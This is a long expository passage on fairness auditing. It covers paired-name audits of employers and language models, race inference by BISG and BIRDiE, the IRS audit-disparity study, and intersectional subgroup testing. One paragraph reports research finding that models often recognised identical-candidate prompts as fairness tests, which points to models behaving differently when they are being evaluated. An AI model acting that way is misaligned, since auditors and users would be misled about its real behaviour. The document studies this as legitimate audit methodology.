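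Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, considers this whole debate misdirected, because the statistical properties of an algorithm often have little connection to what happens to people. The connection may be direct when an institution follows the score automatically, as in Chouldechova's sentencing example, but judges in Broward County could depart from COMPAS ratings. ProPublica and Northpointe both compared the ratings with later arrests, so neither analysis could show how many people spent longer in jail because of the ratings.

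## How do auditors test a system whose records they cannot see?

ProPublica could test COMPAS because it obtained thousands of defendants' scores and could look up their later arrests. Employers, lenders and their software suppliers rarely release such records. An outsider can still send them applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's demographic group, and compare the responses. Researchers developed this paired-input test to study human employers.

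### Fictitious applicants, real employers

In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

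Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger experiment, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent most vacancies four pairs of applications. Each pair had one applicant with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. A computer assigned the names, schools, past jobs and ages at random, so only the names or chance could explain an average difference between the two groups.

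Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 points has a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 2.4. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%. The other 85 may also discriminate, because with about 1,000 applications per company, chance alone can easily shift one company's gap by two or three points.

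Companies treated men and women equally on average, but only because some favoured men and others favoured women. A follow-up paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), named 97 employers and graded their gaps in treatment.

### From employers to software

Kline and colleagues had to give the applicants in a pair different histories because a recruiter would notice two identical résumés. An auditor can submit the same application to a language model twice, in separate sessions, and change only the name. The auditor should draw names at random from a long list for each group, because with one name per group, the auditor couldn't tell an effect of race from an effect of that particular name.

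Suppose an auditor submits 2,000 such pairs to a résumé-screening model:

| | Black name: yes | Black name: no |
|---|---|---|
| **White name: yes** | 900 | 90 |
| **White name: no** | 50 | 960 |

The model says yes to 990 White names (49.5%) and 950 Black names (47.5%). The gap comes entirely from the 140 pairs in which the two decisions differ. Write b for the 90 pairs that favour the White name, c for the 50 that favour the Black name and n for all 2,000 pairs. Then

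gap = (b − c)/n = 2.0 percentage points

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = 0.59 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from 0.8 to 3.2 points. McNemar's test checks whether a split as uneven as 90 to 50 could easily arise by chance. Its statistic, (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), is 10.9 here, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the auditor had instead put the names on 4,000 different applications and found the same rates, the interval would have run from −1.1 to 5.1 points, an inconclusive result.

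To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size Δ at the 5% level, an auditor needs roughly

n = 7.85 × q/Δ²

pairs, where q is the share of pairs with different decisions. For a gap of 2 percentage points (Δ = 0.02), this is about 1,370 pairs if 7% of them differ, as in the example, and about 3,900 if 20% do. Without pairing, the auditor would need about 9,800 applications from each group. A small pilot can provide an estimate of q.

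These calculations assume that every pair is independent. If an auditor puts 40 pairs of names on each of 50 résumés, the 2,000 pairs still cover only 50 work histories. Gao and colleagues tested four pairs on each job posting and handled a similar problem by resampling whole postings to calculate their intervals.

Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which a clinical AI agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeats. If the screening model were that unstable, randomness alone could produce 140 split decisions, and it would be wrong to say that the name had changed 7% of all decisions. The 90-to-50 imbalance would still be evidence of bias, because random changes should favour each group equally often. Auditors therefore need to repeat some queries unchanged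 to learn how much variation to expect.

Names can also change many decisions without favouring either group overall. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries written by language models. The models described identical résumés differently depending on the name, but no group had a consistent advantage. An audit that reported only the average gap would have missed these differences.

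### Why do audits of language models disagree?

Wilson and Caliskan (2025) reported some of the worst results in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*. They used three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, to rank 554 résumés by their similarity to job descriptions. They put different first names on the résumés and tested which groups appeared more often in the top 10%. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test. These percentages are shares of tests and do not measure the size of the gaps.

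The White names were also about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black men's names. The researchers intended this gap to reflect the US population. Some of the White names' advantage could therefore come from how common they are. That would not explain why Black women's names usually did better than Black men's, since the two groups of names were about equally common.

Gao and colleagues found a much smaller gap in GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, and found that most newer models favoured Black names. They asked 14 models whether to call back candidates for real job postings, using 24,024 pairs of candidates per model. GPT-3.5 favoured the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Gao and colleagues say this exceeds the gap among human employers, which they give as 1.6 points, but it is almost identical to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues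 report. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the 13 also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5 favoured men.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias. This may be part of the explanation, but they tested only one model from 2023, and another audit found the opposite bias in GPT-3.5. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to approve or refuse requests for benefits such as loans, visas and scholarships. Both models favoured women, younger people and African Americans. The age of a model therefore cannot explain all the disagreement.

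An audit's results also depend on how the auditor signals group membership. When Huijzer and Chen told GPT-4o in English that a person was African American, the odds of approval were 39% higher than for a European American. When only the name suggested this, they were 17% higher. Stating that the person was a woman raised the odds by 11%, but a woman's name raised them by less than 1%.

Results also depend on the role the auditor asks the model to play. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions also described men in words like "decisive" and women in words like "empathetic". When both versions used the same descriptions, the name, title and pronouns still raised men's estimates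 in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

The most recent models in these hiring audits showed no clear bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five of them on hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests.

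| Audit | Models | Task | Group signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Rank résumés | First name | White names favoured, Black men lowest |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 (2023) | Call back or not | Full name | White names and men favoured |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 models (2024–2026) | Call back or not | Full name | No gap, or Black names and women favoured |
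| Huijzer and Chen | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Approve requests | Stated group or name | African Americans, women and the young favoured |
| Keita and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and three others | Estimate salary | Name, pronouns and descriptions | Men given higher salaries |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models current in 2026 | Rate, decide and rank | Full name | No significant gap |

The 29-model hiring study, which stated each candidate's group, also found modest advantages for women and Black candidates. So most chat models in these audits lean slightly towards women and Black applicants or show no clear gap, except when they estimate salaries. These results give little assurance about embedding models that employers use to rank résumés, because none of these chat-model audits tested that task.

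An audit that finds no significant gap may still be too imprecise to rule out a large one. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, the interval for the callback gap ran from −0.5 to +0.2 percentage points, which rules out a gap as large as the one among human employers. Young and Matthews also found no significant differences by race or sex after correction, but their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 points in decisions to prescribe strong opioids.

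Vohra and Ravikiran also found that one common test reveals almost nothing. When they showed a model four applications that differed only in name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, it ranked them equally every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers then gave the four candidates different qualifications, balanced across racial groups, and the models rarely identified the request as a test. They still detected no racial gap, but the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, which was at least as large as any effect of race they measured. An auditor who always listed White candidates first could mistake this advantage for racial bias.

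Small lapses in matching applications can make a difference look much larger than it is. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for a subset of applications, Black candidates' ratings appeared to fall by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications, and when the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

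### Testing the advertisement

Auditors usually vary the candidate and keep the job the same. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) also varied the wording of the job advertisement. Six small open models, acting as recruiters, scored from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a person described only by sex or race.

| Wording | Group | Average score | Comparison group | Average score |
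|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive ("dominant", "decisive") | Women | 6.72 | Men | 6.85 |
| Cooperative ("supportive", "collaborative") | Women | 7.53 | Men | 7.11 |
| Stresses cultural fit and tradition | Black | 6.25 | White | 6.16 |
| Stresses equal opportunity | Black | 8.45 | White | 7.16 |

Across the six models together, the advertisements' wording mostly removed an advantage for women and Black candidates. Competitive wording left women only 0.13 points below men, and Black candidates scored slightly above White ones even when the advertisement stressed cultural fit. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work at a recruitment company, describe the lower scores in the first and third rows as penalties. One model, Mistral, did score non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones in the cultural-fit condition. These differences are probably larger than they would be with full résumés, because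 the models were given no information about qualifications.

People can't respond to an advertisement they never see, so auditors buy advertisements on a platform and observe whom it shows them to. For example, an auditor might advertise driving jobs at two delivery companies, one whose current drivers are mostly men and one whose drivers are mostly women. The jobs have the same pay and requirements, and the advertisements run at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. If men make up 65% of the people who see the first company's advertisement but only 45% of those who see the second's, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap.

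Comparing the two advertisements' audiences is better than checking whether each advertisement reaches equal numbers of men and women. Other advertisers may pay more to reach women, which would push both advertisements towards men. The auditor should also count people rather than views, because a platform may show one person the same advertisement many times.

An auditor cannot tell from such a test whether the gap came from the platform's predictions of who will click or from the pictures and wording. The auditor can check by swapping pictures between the advertisements. Wilson and Caliskan note that researchers have also used names to uncover discrimination in online advertising. Meta has since built a correction for skewed delivery into its system.

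### What can a matched pair miss?

A name may suggest a person's class or age as well as race. Kline and colleagues stated applicants' ages separately and compared contact rates among names associated with the same race and sex. If employers were reacting to class, those rates should have differed between names associated with richer and poorer families. They found no significant differences, which suggests that employers mainly read the names as signs of race and sex. A language model may react differently, so auditors should repeat this check on each model and state the applicant's age and education.

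A more serious limitation is that real groups differ in ways that swapping names does not change. The pymetrics models did not take applicants' names as input, so changing the names would have had no effect. Yet the models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions tested.

Writing style is one such difference. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style used more of the features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we". The four models they tested generally answered these versions in plainer and less formal language. Adding a man's or woman's name for the sign-off had almost no effect, so a test based only on names would have missed this difference. But rewriting "compose an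 email" as "let's compose an email together" may also change what the user seems to want, and many men write this way too.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real conversations from 1,396 people before questions about medicine, law, benefits, politics and salaries. In some subjects, the answers of Llama 3 and Qwen3 differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half the questions. Both models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users, though the largest average difference was only slightly over $400.

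These conversations were more realistic than rewritten prompts, but they were not matched. They covered different topics, and some users may have stated their identity. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so the study cannot separate race from region. The researchers also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, which probably made its answers easier to change.

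Changing more than a name makes a test more realistic but harder to interpret. If an auditor changes the college, address and writing style along with the name, a gap in outcomes could reflect any of them, and an employer may have a legitimate reason to consider some. To separate their effects, the auditor can change each one alone and then all of them together. Even then, the auditor would need decision records to find the total gap between real groups.

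Critics also object that audit prompts bear little resemblance to real use. Gao and colleagues told models little about each job beyond its title, employer and location, and required a one-word answer. Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic company details could make a bias appear where a simpler test had found none. Young and Matthews found that, depending on the model and its settings, between 6% and 93% of responses gave the same reference patient the higher opioid dose. Auditing a model in general may therefore reveal little about the version a particular hospital or employer uses.

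The best answer to this objection is to test the deployed product through its ordinary application page, as Kline and colleagues did with employers. This tests the whole process, including any staff who review the software's recommendations, but cannot show which part caused a gap. Kline and colleagues found that contact gaps varied little between the outside companies that ran employers' hiring websites, and concluded that screening algorithms were unlikely to explain the differences between employers. Their experiment ended before ChatGPT was released, so a repeat today might find otherwise.

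## How do auditors measure disparities when nobody's group is recorded?

Even when auditors obtain decision records, the records often contain no information about race. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but also generally bars them from asking about it, according to Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. Mortgages are the exception, because lenders must record applicants' race. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, does not collect taxpayers' race at all. LinkedIn asks its US members, but only about 6% have answered, as Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. Auditors in this position usually estimate race from names and addresses. (Bommasani and colleagues could not do so for the applicants who withheld their race, because the pymetrics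 records had no names.)

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census tables that give the racial make-up of each common surname with tables that give the share of each racial group living in each area:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The sign ∝ means the auditor calculates the right-hand side for every race, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

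Suppose a surname is evenly split between two groups, and a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 members of group 2 but only 1 in every 10,000 members of group 1. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.0003 for group 2 and 0.5 × 0.0001 for group 1, so a resident with this surname has a 75% chance of belonging to group 2. If group 2 makes up 10% of the country, it makes up only 25% of this neighbourhood. The resident's probability is higher than that because an evenly split surname must then be nine times as common in group 2 as in group 1.

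The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. This isn't quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near each other. The census category "Asian" also combines people of Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese descent, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. Even so, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have generally found the probabilities well calibrated.

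### From probabilities to a disparity

The simplest way to use the estimates is to assign each person to their most likely group and compare the groups as usual. The other common way is to weight each person by their probabilities, so the resident above counts as three quarters of a member of group 2 and one quarter of a member of group 1. If b is a person's probability of belonging to group 2, and Y is 1 if the lender approves them and 0 otherwise, the weighted approval rate for group 2 is Σ bY / Σ b.

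Both methods can give the wrong disparity even when every probability is correct. Suppose 2,000 loan applicants share the evenly split surname. Half live in the neighbourhood above, where 75% of them belong to group 2, and half live in another, where 25% do. The lender approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 in both places, so the true gap is 20 percentage points. The overall approval rate is 45% in the first neighbourhood and 55% in the second. An auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group compares these rates and finds a gap of 10 points. Weighting mixes the groups even more, giving rates of 52.5% and 47.5% and a gap of 5 points.

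Now suppose approval depends only on where people live, with 40% approved in the first neighbourhood and 60% in the second. Weighting gives the true gap of 10 points. Assigning people to groups gives 20 points, because it counts everyone in the first neighbourhood as a member of group 2.

An auditor can also regress approval on the estimated probability of group membership, and use the slope as an estimate of the gap in approval rates between people certain to be in group 1 and people certain to be in group 2. The table compares the methods. In the last row, belonging to group 2 and living in the first neighbourhood each lower the chance of approval by 10 percentage points.

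| Approval depends on | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 20 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Neighbourhood only | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 30 |

Assigning people to their most likely group can understate or overstate the gap. The error from weighting is more predictable, because weighting understates the gap whenever the lender treats one group worse than the other among people with the same name and address.

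These errors can be large. North Carolina records voters' race, so McCartan and colleagues could compare estimated disparities there with the actual ones. The share of voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters, but the most popular BISG-based method estimated a difference of 24.1 points.

### Bounds, and surnames as an instrument

An auditor can report a range of disparities instead of a single figure. Kallus, Mao and Zhou worked out how to find every disparity consistent with the decisions and the estimated probabilities. These ranges can be very wide. In the first row of the table, the lender could favour group 1 by as much as 60 points or group 2 by as much as 40, depending on which residents of each neighbourhood it approved.

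Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that ranges of this kind could not even show which group the IRS audited more often. They obtained a narrower range by adding assumptions. Let B be 1 for people who really belong to group 2 and 0 for everyone else, and let Y now be 1 when a decision goes against the person. With enough data,

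weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

regression gap = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The covariance in the first equation is positive if group 2 fares worse among people with the same estimated probability. The covariance in the second is positive if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability fare worse, perhaps because they live in poorer areas. If both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates, as in every row of the table (where one covariance is sometimes zero). If their signs differ, the true gap lies outside that range because both estimates err in the same direction. The auditor needs data on some people whose race is known to check the signs.

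McCartan and colleagues aim for a single figure with a method called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), which compares people in the same place who have different surnames. Suppose 75% of local applicants with one surname belong to group 2, as do 25% of those with another, and the lender approves 45% of the first set and 55% of the second. If surname makes no difference among people of the same race, the approval rates a₁ and a₂ for the two groups must satisfy

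0.25a₁ + 0.75a₂ = 45%

0.75a₁ + 0.25a₂ = 55%

The solution is 60% for group 1 and 40% for group 2. Surname is an instrument here, a variable that is related to race but affects the decision only through race. Real data contain thousands of surnames, so the method can use many such comparisons. In the North Carolina test, BIRDiE estimated the difference in party registration at 48.5 points, which removed 80% of the error.

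The assumption fails if the lender reacts to the surname itself, or if the surname reveals something the racial category leaves out. An Asian applicant named Gupta, for example, is likely to have a higher income than the average Asian applicant. McCartan and colleagues suggest using data on finer ethnic groups to address this. Weighting is easier to defend when a manager reads applications on paper, because the manager then has little information that the auditor lacks.

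### Whom does the IRS audit?

Elzayn and colleagues used their bounds to study tax audits, in which the IRS asks people to prove that their returns are correct. They had about 148 million tax returns for 2014, including 780,627 that the IRS chose to audit. They also had the results of another 71,878 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. They estimated race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. They matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records to check the signs of the two covariances, and both were positive.

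The IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as other taxpayers. The difference in audit rates was 0.81 percentage points when estimated by weighting and 1.34 percentage points when estimated by regression. The results were similar when the researchers estimated race from location alone, and for other years between 2010 and 2018.

Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other people, but together these two facts explained only about a fifth of the disparity in the researchers' main breakdown. Among claimants, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. In about two thirds of these audits, the IRS withholds the taxpayer's refund until the audit is over, which can be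 a serious burden.

An automated system called the Dependent Database selected about three quarters of the audited claimants. It did not use race. It looked for people who had claimed too much in credits rather than those who owed the most tax overall. To test whether this target mattered, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same share of claimants. The table gives audit rates estimated by weighting.

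| How claimants are chosen | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted credit errors | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true credit errors | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the disparity. Credit errors often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules, such as one who lived elsewhere for most of the year. These errors were more common among Black claimants (27% to 31%) than among others (15% to 16%), possibly because of differences in family structure. The largest underpayments came mainly from people, disproportionately not Black, who had hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit. Like the health system that predicted cost instead of illness, the IRS had chosen a target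 that related differently to race than its broader goal did.

The target explains only part of the gap. The actual gap was 1.96 points, well above the 1.08 points that would have resulted from perfectly identifying the largest credit errors. Prediction errors probably account for part of the rest. For instance, Black taxpayers' children were much more likely to have birth records with no information about the father, which made it harder for the IRS to confirm that a claim was valid.

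The IRS had practical reasons for its choice. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the agency about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Targeting total underpayment would make the same number of audits nearly ten times as expensive, although Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra tax detected would far exceed the extra cost. With a fixed staff, the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants.

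### What the IRS changed

In a September 2023 letter to Congress, IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel (2023) accepted the study's general findings, which the agency's own work had confirmed. He promised substantially fewer audits focused on tax credits and said the IRS had already adjusted how its risk scores used information about where children live.

In *Tax Enforcement* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found another possible source of bias. The IRS judged its selection system mainly by how few audits ended without a change to the tax return. Audits in which the taxpayer never replied also counted as changes, and IRS research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the IRS used past results to plan new audits, it could end up selecting people who don't answer letters instead of people who break the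 rules. GAO also found that some risk scores varied by sex and dated from 2001. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed them as open after the agency's updates in January 2025.

New audits of credit claimants fell 53% in a year, from 183,607 to 86,521, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA). The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model and planned two machine learning trials, one based on the finding about business income. But as of May 2025, it had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial disparity. A subcommittee advising the Treasury Department (2024) had said it lacked the data to judge whether the changes would work.

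Cutting audits doesn't by itself make the selection fairer. If the IRS had halved its 2014 audit rates for all claimants, the gap would have fallen from 1.96 to 0.98 points, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited. To find out whether the new model helped, the IRS has to compare audit rates within the smaller pool. It told TIGTA that once most of the cases closed, it would estimate the race of the people it had audited. It also agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

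### Inferred race in regression audits

Regulators have also used inferred race to bring cases. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department used it in several actions against car lenders, starting with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether estimates of race could support penalties. Colorado and New York have since considered similar tests for insurers. In these tests, auditors typically regress prices on race and other characteristics, using each person's most likely race in place of their actual race.

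Xin and colleagues tested this method on 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code, then compared regressions that used reported race with regressions that used inferred race. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were White. Almost a third of Black voters were labelled White.

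Based on reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters. Mislabelling alone should have shrunk this gap to $1.71, because each inferred label mixes people from several groups, but the regression on inferred race gave $3.42. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and the income, poverty and unemployment of each zip code, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74). For Asian voters, the unadjusted gap was smaller with inferred race ($1.77) than with reported race ($2.04).

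The overestimate for Black voters resembles the "neighbourhood only" row in the lending example. These premiums varied only with zip code, age and sex, and the inference method tends to label people in a mostly Black or mostly White area as members of the local majority. Real premiums also depend on individual driving and credit histories, so the errors could differ in an insurer's own records. Xin and colleagues recommend such regressions as a diagnostic tool, not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

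### Can language models guess better?

Language models can infer race from names more accurately than BISG. In Dasanaike (2026), *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, models given voters' full names and locations were right up to 83.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for a version of BISG that uses more than the surname. Their accuracy hardly changed without the locations. They also inferred religious sect in Lebanon and caste in India, where auditors lack the tables that BISG requires.

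The accuracy of a disparity estimate depends on which people the method mislabels as well as how many. BISG disproportionately labels Black people in wealthy neighbourhoods as White. If they are also more likely than other Black applicants to get loans, leaving them out of the Black group makes its approval rate look too low. Dasanaike found that language models reduced this kind of bias in estimates of racial gaps. That reduction may matter more to an auditor than the extra 6 points of accuracy.

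### What should the auditor disclose?

Missing group labels can also affect which remedy an auditor recommends. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared five ways of training or adjusting models on US census data, first with complete labels for race and sex and then with some or all of them hidden from the methods. Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, but repeating the audit with complete labels and a different random seed did so in 53.8%. The repeats also used different samples of data, so they varied more than the runs with hidden labels did.

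Tomar argues that auditors should publish this kind of baseline next to every rate, along with the methods they compared and the effects on combinations of race and sex. The experiment used the true labels to measure the results, so it does not show how wrong the disparities would be if race were uncertain. An auditor who estimates race should also disclose how, give the results of more than one method, and say whether anyone has checked the estimates against people's reported race.

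### Privacy and the case for measuring

The main objection to all these methods is that they create sensitive information about people who chose not to give it or were never asked. Osoba and colleagues at LinkedIn warn that someone could identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results or reuse the data to discriminate, and that users may lose trust in the company. These harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is meant to protect. Language models strengthen the objection because anyone with a list of names can use one to guess people's religion or caste.

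LinkedIn's system measures racial disparities without assigning a race to any member. One team holds the estimated probabilities of each member's race, and the product team holds the product's scores and outcomes. Both teams encrypt their data, and the system matches the records without revealing to either team which members they have in common. The first team then calculates weighted totals from the encrypted values, and the product team can decrypt only those totals. The system deletes the individual estimates afterwards.

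To protect the privacy of the 6% of members who reported their race, LinkedIn randomly changes some of their answers before using them. With six categories, it keeps the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 5) and otherwise picks one of the other five at random. A smaller ε gives more privacy and less accuracy. With ε = 2, for example, about 60% of the answers would stay the same. LinkedIn has used the system to test two of its ranking algorithms. Encryption does not correct the errors that weighting introduces, so the system could still understate a disparity.

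Without measuring disparities, a company or agency cannot find or fix them. The IRS did not use race to select claimants, and without the estimates it could have cited that as evidence of fairness. Researchers can also limit who sees the sensitive data. In the study, Treasury economists handled the names and addresses and gave the rest of the team only anonymised results.

Asking people directly would avoid wrong guesses and let them choose whether to disclose their group, but US law often bars lenders from asking, and EU law sets conditions for using sensitive data to test for bias. The people who answer a voluntary survey may also differ from those who don't. Xin and colleagues point to a British government proposal for trusted third parties that would hold demographic data and run the tests, so that insurers never see anyone's race. If a third party collected reliable answers from just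 a random sample, auditors could check the assumptions behind their estimates for everyone else.

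## How do auditors find disadvantaged groups that nobody named in advance?

Auditors usually choose which groups to compare before they start, and often compare them one attribute at a time. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, with 250 women and 250 men in each of two groups. The lender approves only the women in group 1 and the men in group 2. The approval rate is 50% for women, for men, for group 1 and for group 2, so audits by sex and by group would both give an impact ratio of 1, even though the lender refused every man in group 1 and every woman in group 2.

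In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give a version of this example with race and sex and warn that such a pattern can arise by accident. Comparing error rates would not help either if half the people in each of the four combinations would repay, because the true positive rates would also look equal by sex and by group.

The best-known case of testing combinations of demographic traits is "Gender Shades", a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It found that the accuracy of commercial facial analysis systems differed widely between demographic groups. Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez (2025), in *Demographic Benchmarking*, credit it with showing how underrepresentation in training data leads to discriminatory results. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, note that researchers could see these differences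 by comparing each group's accuracy because there were few groups, with many observations in each. Most audits of combinations are harder because they have more groups or fewer observations in each.

### The cost of testing every combination

Two sexes, five races, four age bands and disability status make 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 80 combinations, or cells. If 10,000 people are spread evenly over them, each cell has 125, and the 95% interval around a selection rate of 50% extends about 9 percentage points either way. Real populations are much less even. The Adult dataset contains 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database, yet Lum and colleagues found that many of its combinations of race and ten-year age band had only one member. Auditors often drop such cells, which leaves out people who may already be marginalised.

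Testing many cells also produces large gaps by chance. If the true selection rate were 50% in all 80 cells, the highest observed rate would typically be about 61% and the lowest about 39%. That is an impact ratio of 0.64, so a system that selects every group at the same rate would appear to fail the four-fifths rule.

Lum and colleagues showed that all the common summaries of differences between groups have this upward bias, including the gap between the best and worst group. For the variance, they could calculate the bias exactly:

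average observed variance between cells = true variance between cells + average sampling variance

An auditor can estimate the sampling variance and subtract it from the observed variance across cells. With 125 people per cell and rates near 50%, the sampling variance is 0.5 × 0.5/125 = 0.002. If the observed variance is 0.0029, the corrected variance is 0.0009. The standard deviation of the true rates is then about 3 percentage points, compared with 5.4 before the correction.

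Auditors often measure the uncertainty in this estimate by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the records at random and repeating the calculation on each. Resampling adds its own noise, so the auditor has to subtract roughly twice as much for noise from each new result. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with the model's true accuracy the same for every group, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 runs, the 95% intervals never contained the true variance with the single correction, but did 99.7% of the time with the double correction.

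The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Its true positive rate seemed to differ clearly between races and between age groups. After the double correction, the intervals included zero, though a real difference was still possible.

The auditor also cannot tell from a variance which cell is worst off. The simplest way to find out is to test every cell against a stricter standard. Dividing the usual 5% error allowance by 80 means a cell must differ from 50% by about 15 points, instead of 9, to count as significant. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses bootstrapping to calculate a lower bound on every group's disparity, with all the bounds holding at once with a chosen probability. An auditor can then pick the group that seems worst off after seeing all the results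 and still rely on its bound.

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, make their tests much faster by avoiding bootstrapping. They use the same Benjamini–Hochberg correction that Bommasani and colleagues applied to job positions. In the COMPAS data, their method flagged Black men under 25 for an unusually high rate of positive predictions and found a below-average rate for White women. These are selection rates, so they do not show whether the predictions were wrong more often for either group.

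The method also issues a "certificate of fairness" if it finds no significant disparity. Auditors should be wary of this certificate, because it is easier to get when a company provides data on fewer people.

### Training a second model to find the group

An auditor can list 80 cells, but not every group that many attributes could define. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a definition can require, exclude or ignore, there are 3³⁰ possible groups, or about 206 trillion. Kearns and colleagues search for the worst one instead of testing them all. They measure how badly a system treats a group differently by

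violation = group's share of all people × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate|

For the women of group 2 in the lending example, this is 0.25 × |0 − 0.5| = 0.125.

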